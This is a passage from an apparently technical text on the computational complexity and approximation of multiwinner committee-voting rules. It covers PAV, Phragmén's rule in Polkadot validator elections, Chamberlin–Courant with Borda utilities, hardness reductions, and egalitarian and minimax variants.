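### Is an approximation a voting rule?

Aziz and colleagues note that several methods began as approximations of other rules and were later accepted as rules in their own right. There is a good case for treating sequential PAV the same way, because voters can follow the count seat by seat and a larger committee always contains the smaller one, whereas adding a seat under exact PAV can remove an existing member.

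Kraiczy and Elkind object that a high PAV score does not imply proportionality, so approximation algorithms are of little use to anyone who wants fairness. The 995-point committee shows that they are right about the score, so a committee is not fair just because it has 96 percent of the best score. Their objection is weaker when an organizer adopts sequential PAV as a fixed procedure, knowing how it can fail.

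How much this matters depends on how hard the conditions are to meet on ordinary ballots. *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections* (Boehmer, Glessen and Peters, 2025) estimates the share of possible committees that satisfy them in real participatory budgeting votes. Often most committees did, but in a 2022 vote in Warsaw's Praga-Północ district, only a small fraction satisfied EJR+ for some numbers of seats, and the share changed sharply from one number of seats to the next.

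An organizer can easily avoid the dispute by running any fast algorithm, checking the result for EJR+, and swapping members while a violation remains. Each violation points to a swap that raises the score, so the repaired committee satisfies EJR+ and scores higher than the original. The resulting rule is more complicated, though, and adding a seat may replace existing members.

### Choosing validators for Polkadot

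Polkadot, a blockchain network, uses an algorithm every day to elect a large committee of *validators*, the computers that add new blocks to the chain. The network stays secure as long as fewer than a third of them act maliciously. Anyone can stand as a candidate. Holders of the network's tokens vote by approving up to 16 candidates, and each voter's weight equals their *stake*, the number of tokens they hold. Voters earn rewards when their candidates win and do their job, and they can lose stake when a validator they backed breaks the rules.

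The designers want to avoid underrepresenting a group, because its members lose rewards and may stop voting. They also want to avoid overrepresenting one, because an attacker could then win many seats with little stake. They measure this second danger by the committee's *maximin support*, which they want to be high. It is the largest amount of stake that every winner can have behind it when each voter's stake is divided among the winners it approves.

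Polkadot has to elect 297 validators within its daily cycle, from about 1,000 candidates and with tens of thousands of voters. It uses a rule that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén published in 1894. Voters earn imaginary money at a constant rate proportional to their stake. As soon as a candidate's supporters together hold one unit, the candidate wins a seat and the supporters' money drops to zero. This continues until the seats are full. The rule always provides justified representation but not always EJR+, and it isn't designed to maximize any score. A linear program then divides the stake among the winners, which determines how much each voter loses if a validator misbehaves.

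In *Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice*, Boehmer, Brill and colleagues (2023) collected 496 of these elections, held between July 2021 and May 2023. They recomputed each one under six rules, with the number of seats rounded to 300, and measured the committees but not the running times. Stake was so unevenly distributed that, on average, the 31 voters with the most stake outweighed all the others combined.

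The table gives averages for five of the rules. The PAV scores are per unit of stake. The next two columns give the number of unelected candidates whose supporters have a justified complaint. The last column is the share of all voters' stake that an outside attacker would need in order to replace a third of the committee with its own candidates.

| Rule | PAV score | Violations of justified representation | Violations of EJR+ | Stake needed for a third of the seats |
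|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 2.502 | 28.3 | 32.3 | 14% |
| Sequential PAV | 2.585 | 0 | 0 | not computed |
| Phragmén's rule | 2.578 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Phragmms | 2.578 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Method of Equal Shares | 2.579 | 0 | 0 | not computed |

AV violated justified representation in all 496 elections, even though its score is only about 3 percent below sequential PAV's and its committees share on average 263 of 300 members with those of Phragmén's rule. AV is also much easier to attack, because an attacker can use the same stake to approve 16 of its own candidates at once, whereas Phragmén's rule requires separate stake for each seat.

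Sequential PAV never violated EJR+ in these elections, although it does in constructed examples. This supports accepting it as a rule, at least for ballots like these. The average voter, weighted by stake, had about 9.1 approved validators under AV and between 8.6 and 8.7 under the four proportional rules. This loss of 4 to 5 percent is far smaller than in the worst case.

Phragmms, a newer rule that Polkadot was considering, guarantees a constant share of the best possible maximin support. In the 252 elections where Phragmms and Phragmén's rule chose different committees, the Phragmms committee had higher support 209 times, but never by more than 0.02 percent of the total stake, so the worst-case guarantee made almost no difference on these ballots. Boehmer and colleagues left out a stronger method for the same objective because it takes too much computation. One of their security measures,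 the smallest stake behind any group of winners of a given size, sometimes took more than a day to compute for a single election, which is longer than the time between Polkadot's elections.

The 40 percent figure applies to an outsider who adds new votes and candidates while everyone else's ballots stay the same, not to owners who are already inside. Some large stakeholders run up to 100 candidates each and openly label them as copies, so validators that count as separate under the rule may belong to one company. Ballots and stakes alone are not enough for an election rule to determine how many independent parties hold a third of the seats.

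## Agents who rank the items

When agents rank the items instead of approving some of them, finding the best committee is still NP-hard, but finding one with nearly the best score is much easier. With Borda utilities, an agent whose favourite item is missing gets almost as much from its second or third choice, so only a quite bad committee scores far below the best.

Skowron and colleagues' example of six agents who choose three films from six shows this on a small scale. The agents' rankings give these Borda utilities:

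| Film | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three agents | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Each of two agents | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| One agent | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Total for all six | 23 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The committees that win under the three sets of weights score as follows:

| Committee | Weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 2, 1, 0 | Weights 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
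| 1, 2, 3 | **53** | 70 | 26 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 52 | **77** | 28 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 50 | 75 | **30** |

When the weights change from 1, 0, 0 (CC) to 2, 1, 0, film 2 replaces film 5 on the best committee. Under the new weights, the three agents who like film 2 each gain two points from this swap, and the agent who ranked film 5 first loses four.

Under CC, the average score of all 20 possible committees is 25.5, or 85 percent of the best score. The worst committee (films 3, 4 and 5) still scores 20, whereas a bad committee can score zero with approvals.

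Lu and Boutilier proved that finding the exact optimum is still NP-hard for CC with Borda utilities. Adding dummy items at the top of every ranking, as in the proofs for approvals, extends the result to any rule that counts each agent's best ℓ items, for a fixed ℓ. Skowron and colleagues showed that the problem is also NP-hard with Borda utilities and weights 1, …, 1, 0. They left open whether it is hard when the weights fall in equal steps, such as 3, 2, 1, or by a constant factor, such as 1, q, q².

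### Agents who are not too finicky

Skowron and colleagues trace the difference between approvals and rankings to whether utilities are what they call *non-finicky*. Let u be the highest utility that any agent gives to any item. Utilities are (β, γ)-non-finicky if every agent gives at least βu to at least a share γ of the items. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, for example, every agent values at least half of the items at no less than 80 percent of the maximum.

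Borda utilities have this property for many values at once. When an agent ranks 100 items, its top item is worth 99 points, each of its top 10 at least 90, and each of its top 20 at least 80. In general, each item in the top fraction γ of a ranking is worth at least a fraction 1 − γ of the maximum.

Approvals can be non-finicky too. If every agent approves at least a tenth of the items, the utilities satisfy the definition with β = 1 and γ = 0.1. The hardness results for CC with approvals depend on agents who approve only a tiny share of the items, and so get nothing unless the committee includes one of them.

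### Filling slots

Skowron and colleagues designed an algorithm for such agents that works when only the first ℓ weights are above zero. It gives each agent ℓ slots, which only the agent's γm favourite items can fill. Whenever one of these items joins the committee, it fills one of the agent's free slots. In each round, the algorithm picks the item that fills the most slots.

Take the three agents for whom the greedy algorithm found the best committee, with 84 points under weights 2, 1, 0. Here ℓ is 2, and with γ = 0.5 each agent has three favourites, shown in bold:

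| Item | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **10** | 6 | **8** |
| 2 | **10** | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | **9** | 0 | **10** |
| 4 | 8 | **10** | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | **8** | **10** |
| 6 | 0 | **10** | 7 |

Items 1, 3 and 5 would each fill two slots. Suppose the algorithm picks item 1 and then item 3, which together fill all the slots of agents 1 and 3. Only agent 2 still has free slots, so the last seat goes to item 4, 5 or 6. If it picks item 4, the committee scores 83, one point below the best.

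The guarantee follows from counting free slots. Suppose F slots are free at some point.

1. No agent has more than ℓ slots, so at least F/ℓ agents have a free one.
2. An agent with s free slots has already received ℓ − s of its favourites, so γm − ℓ + s of them are still available. Over all agents with free slots, this adds up to at least F × γm/ℓ. (This step assumes that γm is at least ℓ.)
3. There are at most m items to choose from, so at least one of them is a favourite of F × γ/ℓ or more of these agents. The next choice therefore fills at least a share γ/ℓ of the free slots.
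4. After k rounds, the share of slots still free is at most (1 − γ/ℓ)ᵏ, which is at most exp(−γk/ℓ).

Every filled slot holds an item worth at least β of the maximum. An agent's filled slots also get its highest weights, because the weights never increase. The algorithm therefore reaches at least this share of the best possible score:

β(1 − exp(−γk/ℓ))

For the three agents above, the formula guarantees 42 percent, although the committee reached 99 percent. The guarantee is low because there are only three seats and because the proof compares the committee with a perfect committee, which may not exist, that gives every agent ℓ items of the highest utility.

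With approvals, β is 1. If every agent approves a tenth of the items and only its best selected item counts, ten seats guarantee 63.2 percent, which is the same as the guarantee for CC in general. Thirty seats raise the guarantee to 95 percent.

### How far down the rankings to look

With Borda utilities, the organizer can choose γ. A small γ means that each filled slot holds an excellent item, but more slots may stay empty. Since β is 1 − γ, the guarantee is (1 − γ)(1 − exp(−γk/ℓ)), and a convenient choice makes the two losses equal:

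γ = exp(−γk/ℓ)

The solution uses the *Lambert function* W, where W(z) is the number w for which w × eʷ = z. It gives γ = W(k/ℓ)/(k/ℓ), and the guarantee becomes (1 − γ)², which is at least

1 − 2W(k/ℓ)/(k/ℓ)

If only the best item counts, W(20) is about 2.2, so with 20 seats the algorithm uses the top 11 percent of each ranking and guarantees about 78 percent of the best score. With 100 seats, it uses the top 3.4 percent and guarantees about 93 percent. If the best five items count, 100 seats give the same guarantee as 20 seats do when only the best item counts.

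The slot-filling algorithm's guarantee approaches 100 percent as the number of seats grows, so combining it with an exhaustive search for small committees gives a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS). To guarantee 99 percent of the best possible score when only the best item counts, the organizer runs the slot-filling algorithm if there are at least 1,060 seats and scores every possible committee when there are fewer. The running time is polynomial because the exponent never exceeds 1,059, but an exponent near that size makes the method too slow to use.

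The PTAS also covers weights that fall by a constant factor, as in the library whose journals may be out on loan. If a third of the journals are missing at any time, the first five weights make up more than 99 percent of the total, so ignoring the rest barely changes a committee's score. The same shortcut doesn't work for PAV, whose first five weights make up only 44 percent of the total with 100 seats. *Allocation Proportionality of OWA--Based Committee Scoring Rules* (2026) calls the rule that combines PAV's weights with Borda utilities Harmonic Borda.

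Because the algorithm ignores the lower part of each ranking, agents don't have to fill it in. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2013), in *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation*, mention that Polish parliamentary elections have 460 seats and about 6,000 candidates. In a single national election of that size under CC, each voter would need to name only about 60 candidates for a guarantee of 98 percent, though that is still more than most voters would put up with.

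### Comparing with a random committee

Munagala, Shen and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule*, proved that simpler methods do better than this guarantee. They measure a committee under CC by the average rank of each agent's best chosen item, where rank 1 is the favourite. For a random committee, the expected value is

(m + 1)/(k + 1)

because k random items divide a ranking into k + 1 gaps of equal expected length. With 100 items and ten seats, agents get on average about their ninth favourite. A random draw therefore already gives them 92 percent of the highest possible Borda utility.

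No method can guarantee a better average rank, however long it runs, because every committee has this average when each possible ranking of the items occurs exactly once.

The greedy algorithm's average rank is never more than twice the random average. The usual proof for submodular scores guarantees only that each round closes 1/k of the remaining gap, but with rankings, progress is much faster while agents are badly served. If an agent's best chosen item has rank 30, adding any one of the 29 items above it would improve that rank by between 1 and 29 places, and these improvements total 435. At rank 10, the total is only 45. The greedy algorithm's next item helps at least as much as the average unchosen item, so if the current average rank is R, the next item lowers it by roughly R²/(2(m + 1)) or more. Repeating this for all k items gives an average rank of at most 2(m + 1)/(k + 1), and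 so at least 1 − 2/(k + 1) of the best score. The factor of two can't be lowered below 1.962, because in one constructed election the greedy algorithm's average rank is 1.962 times the random average.

If each agent's best s items count equally, instead of only the best one, the greedy guarantee is 1 − 2s/(k + 1). With k = 100 seats and s = 5 counted items, this is 90 percent, compared with 78 percent for the slot-filling algorithm.

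The *Banzhaf rule* always finds a committee that scores at least as much as a random one does on average. It too fills one seat at a time, but it picks the item that would give the highest average final score if random items filled the remaining seats. Among the six films, committees that include film 1 average 27.8 under CC, the highest average for any film, so film 1 gets the first seat. Adding film 5 or film 6 raises the average to 28.5, and adding the other completes the best committee, which scores 30. This average never falls from one round to the next, because at least one available item must be as good as the average of them all. The average starts at the random committee's expected score, so the final committee scores at least that much.

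The guarantees for CC with Borda utilities are then as follows:

| Method | 10 seats | 20 seats | 100 seats | Seats needed for 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-filling | 65% | 78% | 93% | 1,060 |
| Greedy | 82% | 90% | 98% | 199 |
| Banzhaf rule | 91% | 95% | 99% | 99 |

With the Banzhaf rule, a 90 percent guarantee requires exhaustive search only for committees of eight or fewer items. Choosing eight items from 100 means scoring about 186 billion committees, which takes about three minutes at a billion per second.

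The Banzhaf rule falls short of the best score by at most a fraction 1/(k + 1), and Munagala and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce this bound by any fixed percentage unless NP equals ZPP. They start from Feige's hard elections for approvals, in which each item has n/k supporters, and add many filler items. Each agent ranks the items it approves first, then the fillers in random order, then the items it doesn't approve. If there are k original items such that every agent approves at least one of them, choosing those k gives every agent an item near the top of its ranking.

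Otherwise, mixing original items and fillers doesn't help much. With 100 seats, 40 original items serve at most 40 percent of the agents. The other 60 percent depend on the 60 fillers, and the filler each of them likes best has an average rank of about m/61. The average over all agents is then about m/102, almost the same as for a random committee. Finding a much better committee would therefore mean solving Feige's problem.

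A practical drawback of the Banzhaf rule is that its choices depend on the number of seats, so adding a seat can displace existing members. This never happens with the greedy algorithm. No method that only adds members can match the random average in every election, but the proved gap is only about 1.5 percent.

A high CC score doesn't guarantee a large group its favorite item either. Suppose there are 10,000 items and 99 seats. A third of the agents rank a first and b second, another third rank b first and a last, and the rest rank both at the bottom. The other items appear in every possible order. The best CC committee consists of b and 98 of the other items, although a third of the agents prefer a to everything on it. If a replaced one of the 98, the highest-ranked committee member for each of those agents would be only one place higher, while for the agents who rank both a and b at the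 bottom it would be slightly more than one place lower on average.

### Satisfaction and dissatisfaction

Under CC, an agent's *dissatisfaction* is the number of items it ranks above its best chosen item. An agent that gets its favourite has a dissatisfaction of 0 and a Borda utility of m − 1, and each place further down adds 1 to the first number and takes 1 from the second. For any committee,

total satisfaction + total dissatisfaction = n(m − 1)

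The committee with the highest satisfaction is therefore also the one with the lowest dissatisfaction. But the approximation ratios for the two can be very different, because the same loss can be a small fraction of the highest satisfaction but many times the lowest dissatisfaction.

In the six-film example, the best CC committee has a dissatisfaction of 0 and the worst has 10. If we add 94 films that every agent ranks below the original six, each agent's utility for each original film rises by 94, so the best of the original committees now scores 594 and the worst 584. The worst committee's score has risen from 67 to 98 percent of the best committee's, although the agents still get the same films and the dissatisfactions are still 0 and 10.

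An algorithm that guarantees at least half of the highest possible satisfaction may give every agent an item from the middle of its ranking, even when some committee would give every agent its favourite. By contrast, Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2012), in *Fully Proportional Representation as Resource Allocation*, expected very good results from an algorithm that keeps dissatisfaction within twice the lowest possible level. Such an algorithm must find a committee with zero dissatisfaction if one exists, because twice zero is zero.

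They proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total dissatisfaction within a factor of two of the lowest possible, or within any other constant factor r. The proof turns Vertex Cover into an election with rankings. Each edge becomes an agent, and each vertex becomes a block of r × n items, one of which is its main item. An agent ranks the main items of its edge's two ends first and second, followed by the rest of the second end's block and then everything else. If k vertices cover all the edges, choosing their main items gives every agent its first or second choice, so total dissatisfaction is at most n. If no k vertices do, at least one agent has no chosen item among its top two or in the rest of the block that follows, and its dissatisfaction alone exceeds r × n. An algorithm that always came within a factor r of the lowest dissatisfaction could tell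 these cases apart and so solve Vertex Cover. The same elections show that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard.

For the path a–b–c–d with r = 10, there are three agents and four blocks of 30 items. If the two seats go to the main items of b and c, two agents get their favourite and the third gets its second choice, so the total dissatisfaction is 1. If the seats go to the main items of a and b, the agent for c–d is left with an item it ranks below at least 31 others. If exactly 31 items rank above it, this committee has 31 times the lowest possible dissatisfaction, but its satisfaction score is still 326, or 92 percent of the best possible score of 356.

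The later result by Munagala and colleagues is even stronger. Unless NP equals ZPP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to stay within a factor of k¹⁰ of the lowest dissatisfaction, or of any other fixed power of k. (They count the favourite as 1 rather than 0, which makes the result harder to prove, since the lowest dissatisfaction can then never be zero.)

The average rank is more informative to an organizer than a percentage of Borda points. "Passengers get on average their ninth favourite of 100 films" describes what they receive, while "92 percent of the maximum" sounds better than it is. In experiments by Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko, the best algorithms reached at least 90 percent of the best satisfaction on real and artificial rankings. That figure calls for the same caution, because under CC a random committee also reaches 90 percent on average once it has nine seats.

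Even when average satisfaction is high, some agents can get only an item near the bottom of their ranking. Under CC with Borda utilities, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best possible satisfaction for the worst-off agent, unless FPT equals W[2]. The problem becomes easy again if the guarantee can leave out a small minority. With 20 seats, the slot-filling algorithm can guarantee at least 95 percent of the agents an item from the top 15 percent of their ranking.

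### When someone finds a better committee

In an election, a committee whose score is only close to the best can cause a dispute. Skowron and colleagues describe an electoral commission that announces such a committee, after which a party presents one with a higher score. To prevent a deadlock, they suggest that the law prescribe a particular algorithm, which then becomes the voting rule, or that the commission publish the ballots with its committee and accept better proposals until a deadline.

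The second method works because anyone can check quickly which of two committees scores higher. But a better committee may exist even if nobody submits one. Sonar, Dey and Misra (2020) show in *On the complexity of Winner Verification and Candidate Winner for Multiwinner Voting* that deciding whether a given committee is optimal under CC is coNP-complete, for rankings as well as approvals. So unless NP equals coNP, there is in general no short proof that a committee is optimal.

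Deciding whether any optimal committee would have included a particular losing candidate is at least as hard. This problem is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a fast algorithm could solve if it could also get instant answers to a number of NP questions that grows at most logarithmically with the input's size. For CC, the commission could use such answers to find the best possible score by repeatedly halving the range of possible scores, and then ask whether a committee with that candidate reaches it.

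## Agents who care about their worst or second-best item

The guarantees so far all depend on weights that never increase from one position to the next. If any weight does increase, fast algorithms can guarantee much less, and probably almost nothing for agents who judge a committee by its worst item.

Such weights make sense when someone else will hand out the items. Suppose a department picks ten thesis topics and its office assigns one to each student by a method the students don't know. A cautious student judges the list by the worst topic on it. Decision theorists call this the *Wald criterion*, and Skowron and colleagues represent it with the weights 0, …, 0, 1. If the office promises every student one of their two favourites from the list, a cautious student counts only the second-best topic, and the weights are 0, 1, 0, …, 0. The same weights fit a voter who needs two allies on a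 council, one to propose a motion and one to second it.

### Items that are worth more together

The greedy algorithm's guarantee requires submodularity, which second-best weights lack even with one agent. In an example by Skowron and colleagues, the agent values items a, b, c and d at 10, 9, 2 and 1. Adding a to the set {c, d} raises the second-best value by 1, from 1 to 2. Adding a to the larger set {b, c, d} raises it by 7, from 2 to 9, because the second-best value is high only when the set contains both a and b.

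The greedy algorithm can then fail completely. Suppose there are two seats, 100 agents approve a and b, and 101 others approve only c. Choosing a and b scores 100 points. But no item adds a point on its own, so the algorithm's first choice depends on how it breaks ties. If it breaks them by number of approvals, it picks c first and scores zero whichever item it adds next.

### Both ends of an edge

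In the hardness proofs for CC, each edge of a graph represents an agent who approves the two items at its ends and adds a point if the committee contains at least one of them. With second-best weights, the agent adds a point only if the committee contains both. The score is then the number of edges with both ends in the committee, so finding the best committee means finding the k vertices with the most edges among them, which is the *Densest-k-Subgraph* problem.

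The earlier graph with seven edges shows the difference. Four of its items are all joined to one another, the other two are joined by a single edge, and the committee has four seats. CC picks three items from the group of four and one of the other two. This committee touches all seven edges but includes both ends of only three. Under second-best weights, the winning committee is the group of four, which includes both ends of six edges.

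The exact problem is NP-hard, since a committee contains every possible edge only if its members are all joined to one another. Skowron and colleagues also show that any approximation ratio for second-best weights would carry over to Densest-k-Subgraph. If the first non-zero weight comes after second place, they add dummy items that every agent approves to use up the extra zeros. Weights after the first non-zero one make no difference, because no agent approves enough items to reach them, so the result also covers the weights 0, 1, 1, …, 1.

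There is a wide gap between the best known approximation for Densest-k-Subgraph and the proven limits on approximating it. The best known algorithm, by Bhaskara and others, guarantees roughly a 1/m^(1/4) share of the optimum on a graph with m vertices, or about a tenth for 10,000 vertices, ignoring constant factors. *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2026) notes that nobody has proved it NP-hard to come within even a factor of 1.001 of the optimum.

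The strong negative results depend on other assumptions. *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (Manurangsi, 2016) turns a 3-SAT formula into a graph. Each vertex is an assignment of truth values to some of the variables, and an edge joins two vertices if their assignments agree on any shared variables and together violate no clause. If the formula is satisfiable, the vertices that are parts of one satisfying assignment are all joined to one another. If every assignment to the whole formula violates at least a fixed share of the clauses, any set of the same number of vertices has very few edges.

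This graph is far too large for a proof based on P ≠ NP. The proof originally assumed ETH, so Manurangsi revised it in October 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced that ETH was false. It now assumes only what *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* calls weak ETH, and still rules out every constant ratio. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* proves that this assumption is equivalent to a hypothesis Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Raghavendra and Steurer had earlier ruled out every constant ratio under a stronger form of the Unique Games Conjecture. A constant ratio for second-best weights would therefore be a major surprise, though it would not show that P equals NP.

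### Approving the whole committee

On approval ballots, an agent with the weights 0, …, 0, 1 adds a point only if it approves every chosen item. The example with ten agents and seven items has 35 possible committees of three. The committee {a, b, c} scores 6, {d, e, f} scores 3, and the other 33 score 0.

Skowron and colleagues compare this to finding a *biclique*, which is a set of vertices on each side of a two-sided graph with every possible edge between the two sets. Here the agents are on one side and the items on the other, and an edge joins each agent to each item it approves. A committee of k items and the x agents who approve all of them form a biclique with k × x edges. An algorithm that found good committees for every k could therefore approximately solve the *Maximum Edge Biclique* problem, which is to find the biclique with the most edges.

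With n agents and n items, it is trivial to guarantee a share of 1/n. One picks any agent who approves at least k items and chooses k of them, which scores at least 1, while no committee scores more than n. Feige and Kogan showed that fast algorithms can hardly improve on this. For some constant c, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a share of

2^(c√(log n)) / n

unless 3-SAT with s variables has an algorithm that takes only about 2 to the power s^(3/4) steps. The numerator grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The algorithms that refuted ETH are much slower than 2 to the power s^(3/4) on large formulas, so they don't affect this bound.

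*Inapproximability of Maximum Biclique Problems, Minimum k-Cut and Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from the *Small Set Expansion Hypothesis*. This hypothesis says it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs in which some small set of vertices has almost no edges leaving it from graphs in which nearly all the edges of every small set lead out of it. If it is true, and if randomized algorithms can't solve every problem in NP quickly, then no fast algorithm for bicliques guarantees a share of 1/n^c for any fixed c below 1, even 0.99. The hypothesis is still open, and *Two (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction* assumed it as recently as November 2026.

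An organizer can still give these weights to an exact solver, but the integer program needs an extra constraint to sort each agent's chosen items from best to worst.

### Rankings help with the second-best item

When each agent's utility is the Borda score of their second-best selected item, the selection problem has a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS), because each agent has many acceptable pairs of items. Skowron and colleagues' algorithm fills half the seats with items from the top of the rankings and the other half with items from just below.

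Suppose there are 100 seats. The algorithm first chooses 50 items so that at least 97.6 percent of the agents rank one of them in the top 7.5 percent of their list. It then chooses another 50 so that at least 97.6 percent of those agents also rank one of the new items in the next 7.5 percent. At least 95 percent of all agents then have two chosen items in the top 15 percent of their ranking. For each of these agents, the second-best chosen item is worth at least 85 percent of the maximum, so the total is at least about 81 percent of the best possible.

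The method works for any fixed position ℓ, assigning k/ℓ seats to each of ℓ bands of the ranking. It doesn't help with the worst item, because there would then be as many bands as seats. Skowron and colleagues left open how closely a fast algorithm can approximate that case for Borda utilities.

### A zero at either end

The weights 1, …, 1, 0 and 0, 1, …, 1 each ignore one item, and finding the exact optimum is NP-hard for both. The problem has a PTAS under the first weights, but under the second it probably has no polynomial-time constant-factor approximation.

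The PTAS mostly ignores the zero. It picks the k items with the highest total utility, as if all the weights were equal. To see what this loses, let T be the sum of one agent's utilities for the chosen items. The weighted utility is at most α₁T, since no weight exceeds the first. It is also at least the average weight times T, because the higher weights go to the better items. The committee with the highest unweighted total therefore reaches at least this share of the best weighted score:

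(α₁ + … + αₖ) / (kα₁)

For the weights 1, …, 1, 0, this is (k − 1)/k. To guarantee 99 percent, an organizer can add up utilities if there are at least 100 seats and try every committee if there are fewer. The same argument works for any non-increasing weights that are nearly constant. For example, if the weights fall from 1 in steps of 0.001, adding up utilities guarantees 95 percent with 100 seats.

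The weights 0, 1, …, 1 ignore each agent's best item on the committee, which may be the only one the agent likes. Suppose there are 100 seats. Each of 100 items has ten supporters who approve nothing else, and another 100 items all have the same nine supporters. Approval Voting picks the first 100 items, which have 1,000 approvals in total but score zero under these weights. The other 100 items would score 891, with 99 points from each of the nine agents.

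*Multiwinner Analogues of Plurality Rule* (2016) finds the same divide among rules that score a committee by how many of its members each agent ranks in its top k. If each additional member adds no more to the score than the previous one, the greedy guarantee of 63.2 percent applies. For one rule where later members add more, a constant-factor approximation would imply one for finding the densest subgraph with at most k vertices, which also seems very unlikely.

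### Mixing the best and the worst

The *Hurwicz criterion* is a compromise for people who don't know which item they will get. It gives weight λ to the best chosen item and 1 − λ to the worst, where λ measures optimism on a scale from 0 to 1. In the ten-agent example, the committee a, b, c scores 6 for every λ, because its six supporters approve both their best and their worst item. The committee a, d, g scores 10λ, so it wins when λ is above 0.6.

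The weights rise at the end, yet a fast algorithm can guarantee a constant ratio by ignoring the worst item and using the greedy algorithm for CC. An agent's mix of best and worst is never worth more than its best item, so the best Hurwicz score is at most the best CC score. And any committee's Hurwicz score is at least λ times its CC score. Together with the greedy guarantee for CC, this gives a ratio of

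λ(1 − 1/e)

or 57 percent for λ = 0.9 and 32 percent for λ = 0.5. With Borda utilities, the PTAS for CC raises the guarantee to any ratio below λ.

Skowron and colleagues say their result has "a bitter-sweet taste" because it amounts to advising people to use CC instead. If every agent approves the same k items, a committee with one of them and k − 1 items that nobody approves has a perfect CC score, but only a share λ of the best Hurwicz score. An algorithm that only optimizes CC therefore doesn't help anyone who chose the Hurwicz weights out of concern about the worst item. Skowron and colleagues add that for large λ, the result may instead mean there is seldom a good reason to prefer these weights to CC. This is reasonable at λ = 0.9, where an optimal CC committee loses at most a tenth of the best Hurwicz score, but not at λ = 0.5, where it can lose half.

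### The worst-off agent

So far the weights have applied to the items within each agent's utility, and a committee's score has been the unweighted sum of those utilities. Applying weights to the agents instead gives a different problem. In the *egalitarian* version, a committee's score is the utility of the agent who gets least from it.

If a committee is scored by its least satisfied agent, even Approval Voting is impossible to approximate in polynomial time on approval ballots unless P equals NP. A committee scores at least 1 if it gives every agent an approved item, and 0 otherwise. When a committee with a positive score exists, an algorithm with any positive approximation ratio has to find one, which means solving Hitting Set, an NP-hard problem.

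Aziz, Faliszewski and colleagues (2018), in *Egalitarian Committee Scoring Rules*, studied the egalitarian versions of several rules for rankings. With Borda utilities, the change makes one problem harder and another easier:

| What each agent counts | Highest sum over agents | Best result for the worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|
| All chosen items | easy | NP-hard |
| Its best chosen item (CC) | NP-hard | NP-hard |
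| Its worst chosen item | NP-hard | easy |

The last case is easy because the score is the lowest utility that any agent gives to any chosen item, so we can find each item's lowest utility and take the k items with the highest values. Among the six films with Borda utilities, the lowest utilities are 0, 0, 2, 0, 1 and 1, so this method picks films 3, 5 and 6, and every agent's worst film is worth 1. Maximizing the sum of the agents' worst utilities picks films 1, 2 and 3 instead, for a total of 9, but three of the six agents then have a film worth 0 to them.

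Under egalitarian rules, a thousand agents with identical rankings count no more than one. This protects small minorities but lets a single outlier decide the result. For CC, the egalitarian and utilitarian versions may differ little in practice. Aziz and colleagues generated elections with 100 agents and 100 items placed at random on a map, computed committees of ten, and found that the two versions chose items from nearly the same places. The study left out the rule that sums each agent's score for its worst item because it was particularly hard to compute.

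Egalitarian scores also produce many ties. Elkind and Ismaili (2015), in *OWA-Based Extensions of the Chamberlin–Courant Rule*, give an example with six agents, six items and two seats, where the highest CC total is 27 but leaves the worst-off agent with 2. Several other committees give every agent at least 3. The highest total among these is 26, so raising the minimum from 2 to 3 lowers the total by one point.

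Software that solves CC can find this committee. For a threshold z, one sets every utility below z to zero and adds the same large bonus to all the others. One can then tell from the best CC score whether some committee gives every agent at least z. Repeating this for each possible z finds the highest minimum. The bonus doesn't change which of the committees that reach this minimum has the highest sum.

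### Minimax approval voting

*Minimax approval voting*, which Brams and others proposed in 2007, chooses the committee that minimizes the largest distance to any ballot. The distance is the number of approved items left out plus the number of unapproved items chosen. If all agents approve the same number of items, this is the same as maximizing the smallest number of approved items that any agent gets.

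When ballots differ in size, the rule can favour agents who are already satisfied. Suppose there are three seats, one agent approves ten items, and another approves a single different item. If all three seats go to the first agent's items, the distances are 7 and 4. Giving one seat to the second agent's item changes them to 9 and 2. This raises the larger distance, so the rule gives the second agent nothing.

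Finding the best committee, the one whose maximum distance from any ballot is smallest, is NP-hard. But if that smallest maximum is D, Approval Voting always picks a committee within 3D of every ballot. Approval Voting minimizes the average distance, so its average is at most D, and at least one ballot is within D of its committee. That ballot is also within D of the best committee, so the two committees differ by at most 2D. Every ballot is within D of the best committee and therefore within 3D of the one Approval Voting picks.

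Caragiannis and others reduced the factor to 2 with a linear program, and Byrka and Sornat found a PTAS (*PTAS for Minimax Approval Voting*, 2014). Cygan, Kowalik and colleagues then gave a faster randomized scheme (*Approximation and Parameterized Complexity of Minimax Approval Voting*, 2016). They also proved that, if ETH holds, a known exact algorithm whose running time depends mainly on the largest distance is essentially optimal.

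These guarantees are weaker than they sound. If there are ten seats and every ballot lists ten items, an agent has distance 20 when the committee includes none of its approved items and 18 when it includes one. A committee that includes none of some agent's approved items can therefore be within 12 percent of the best distance, even when another committee would include at least one for every agent.

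### Between the sum and the worst-off agent

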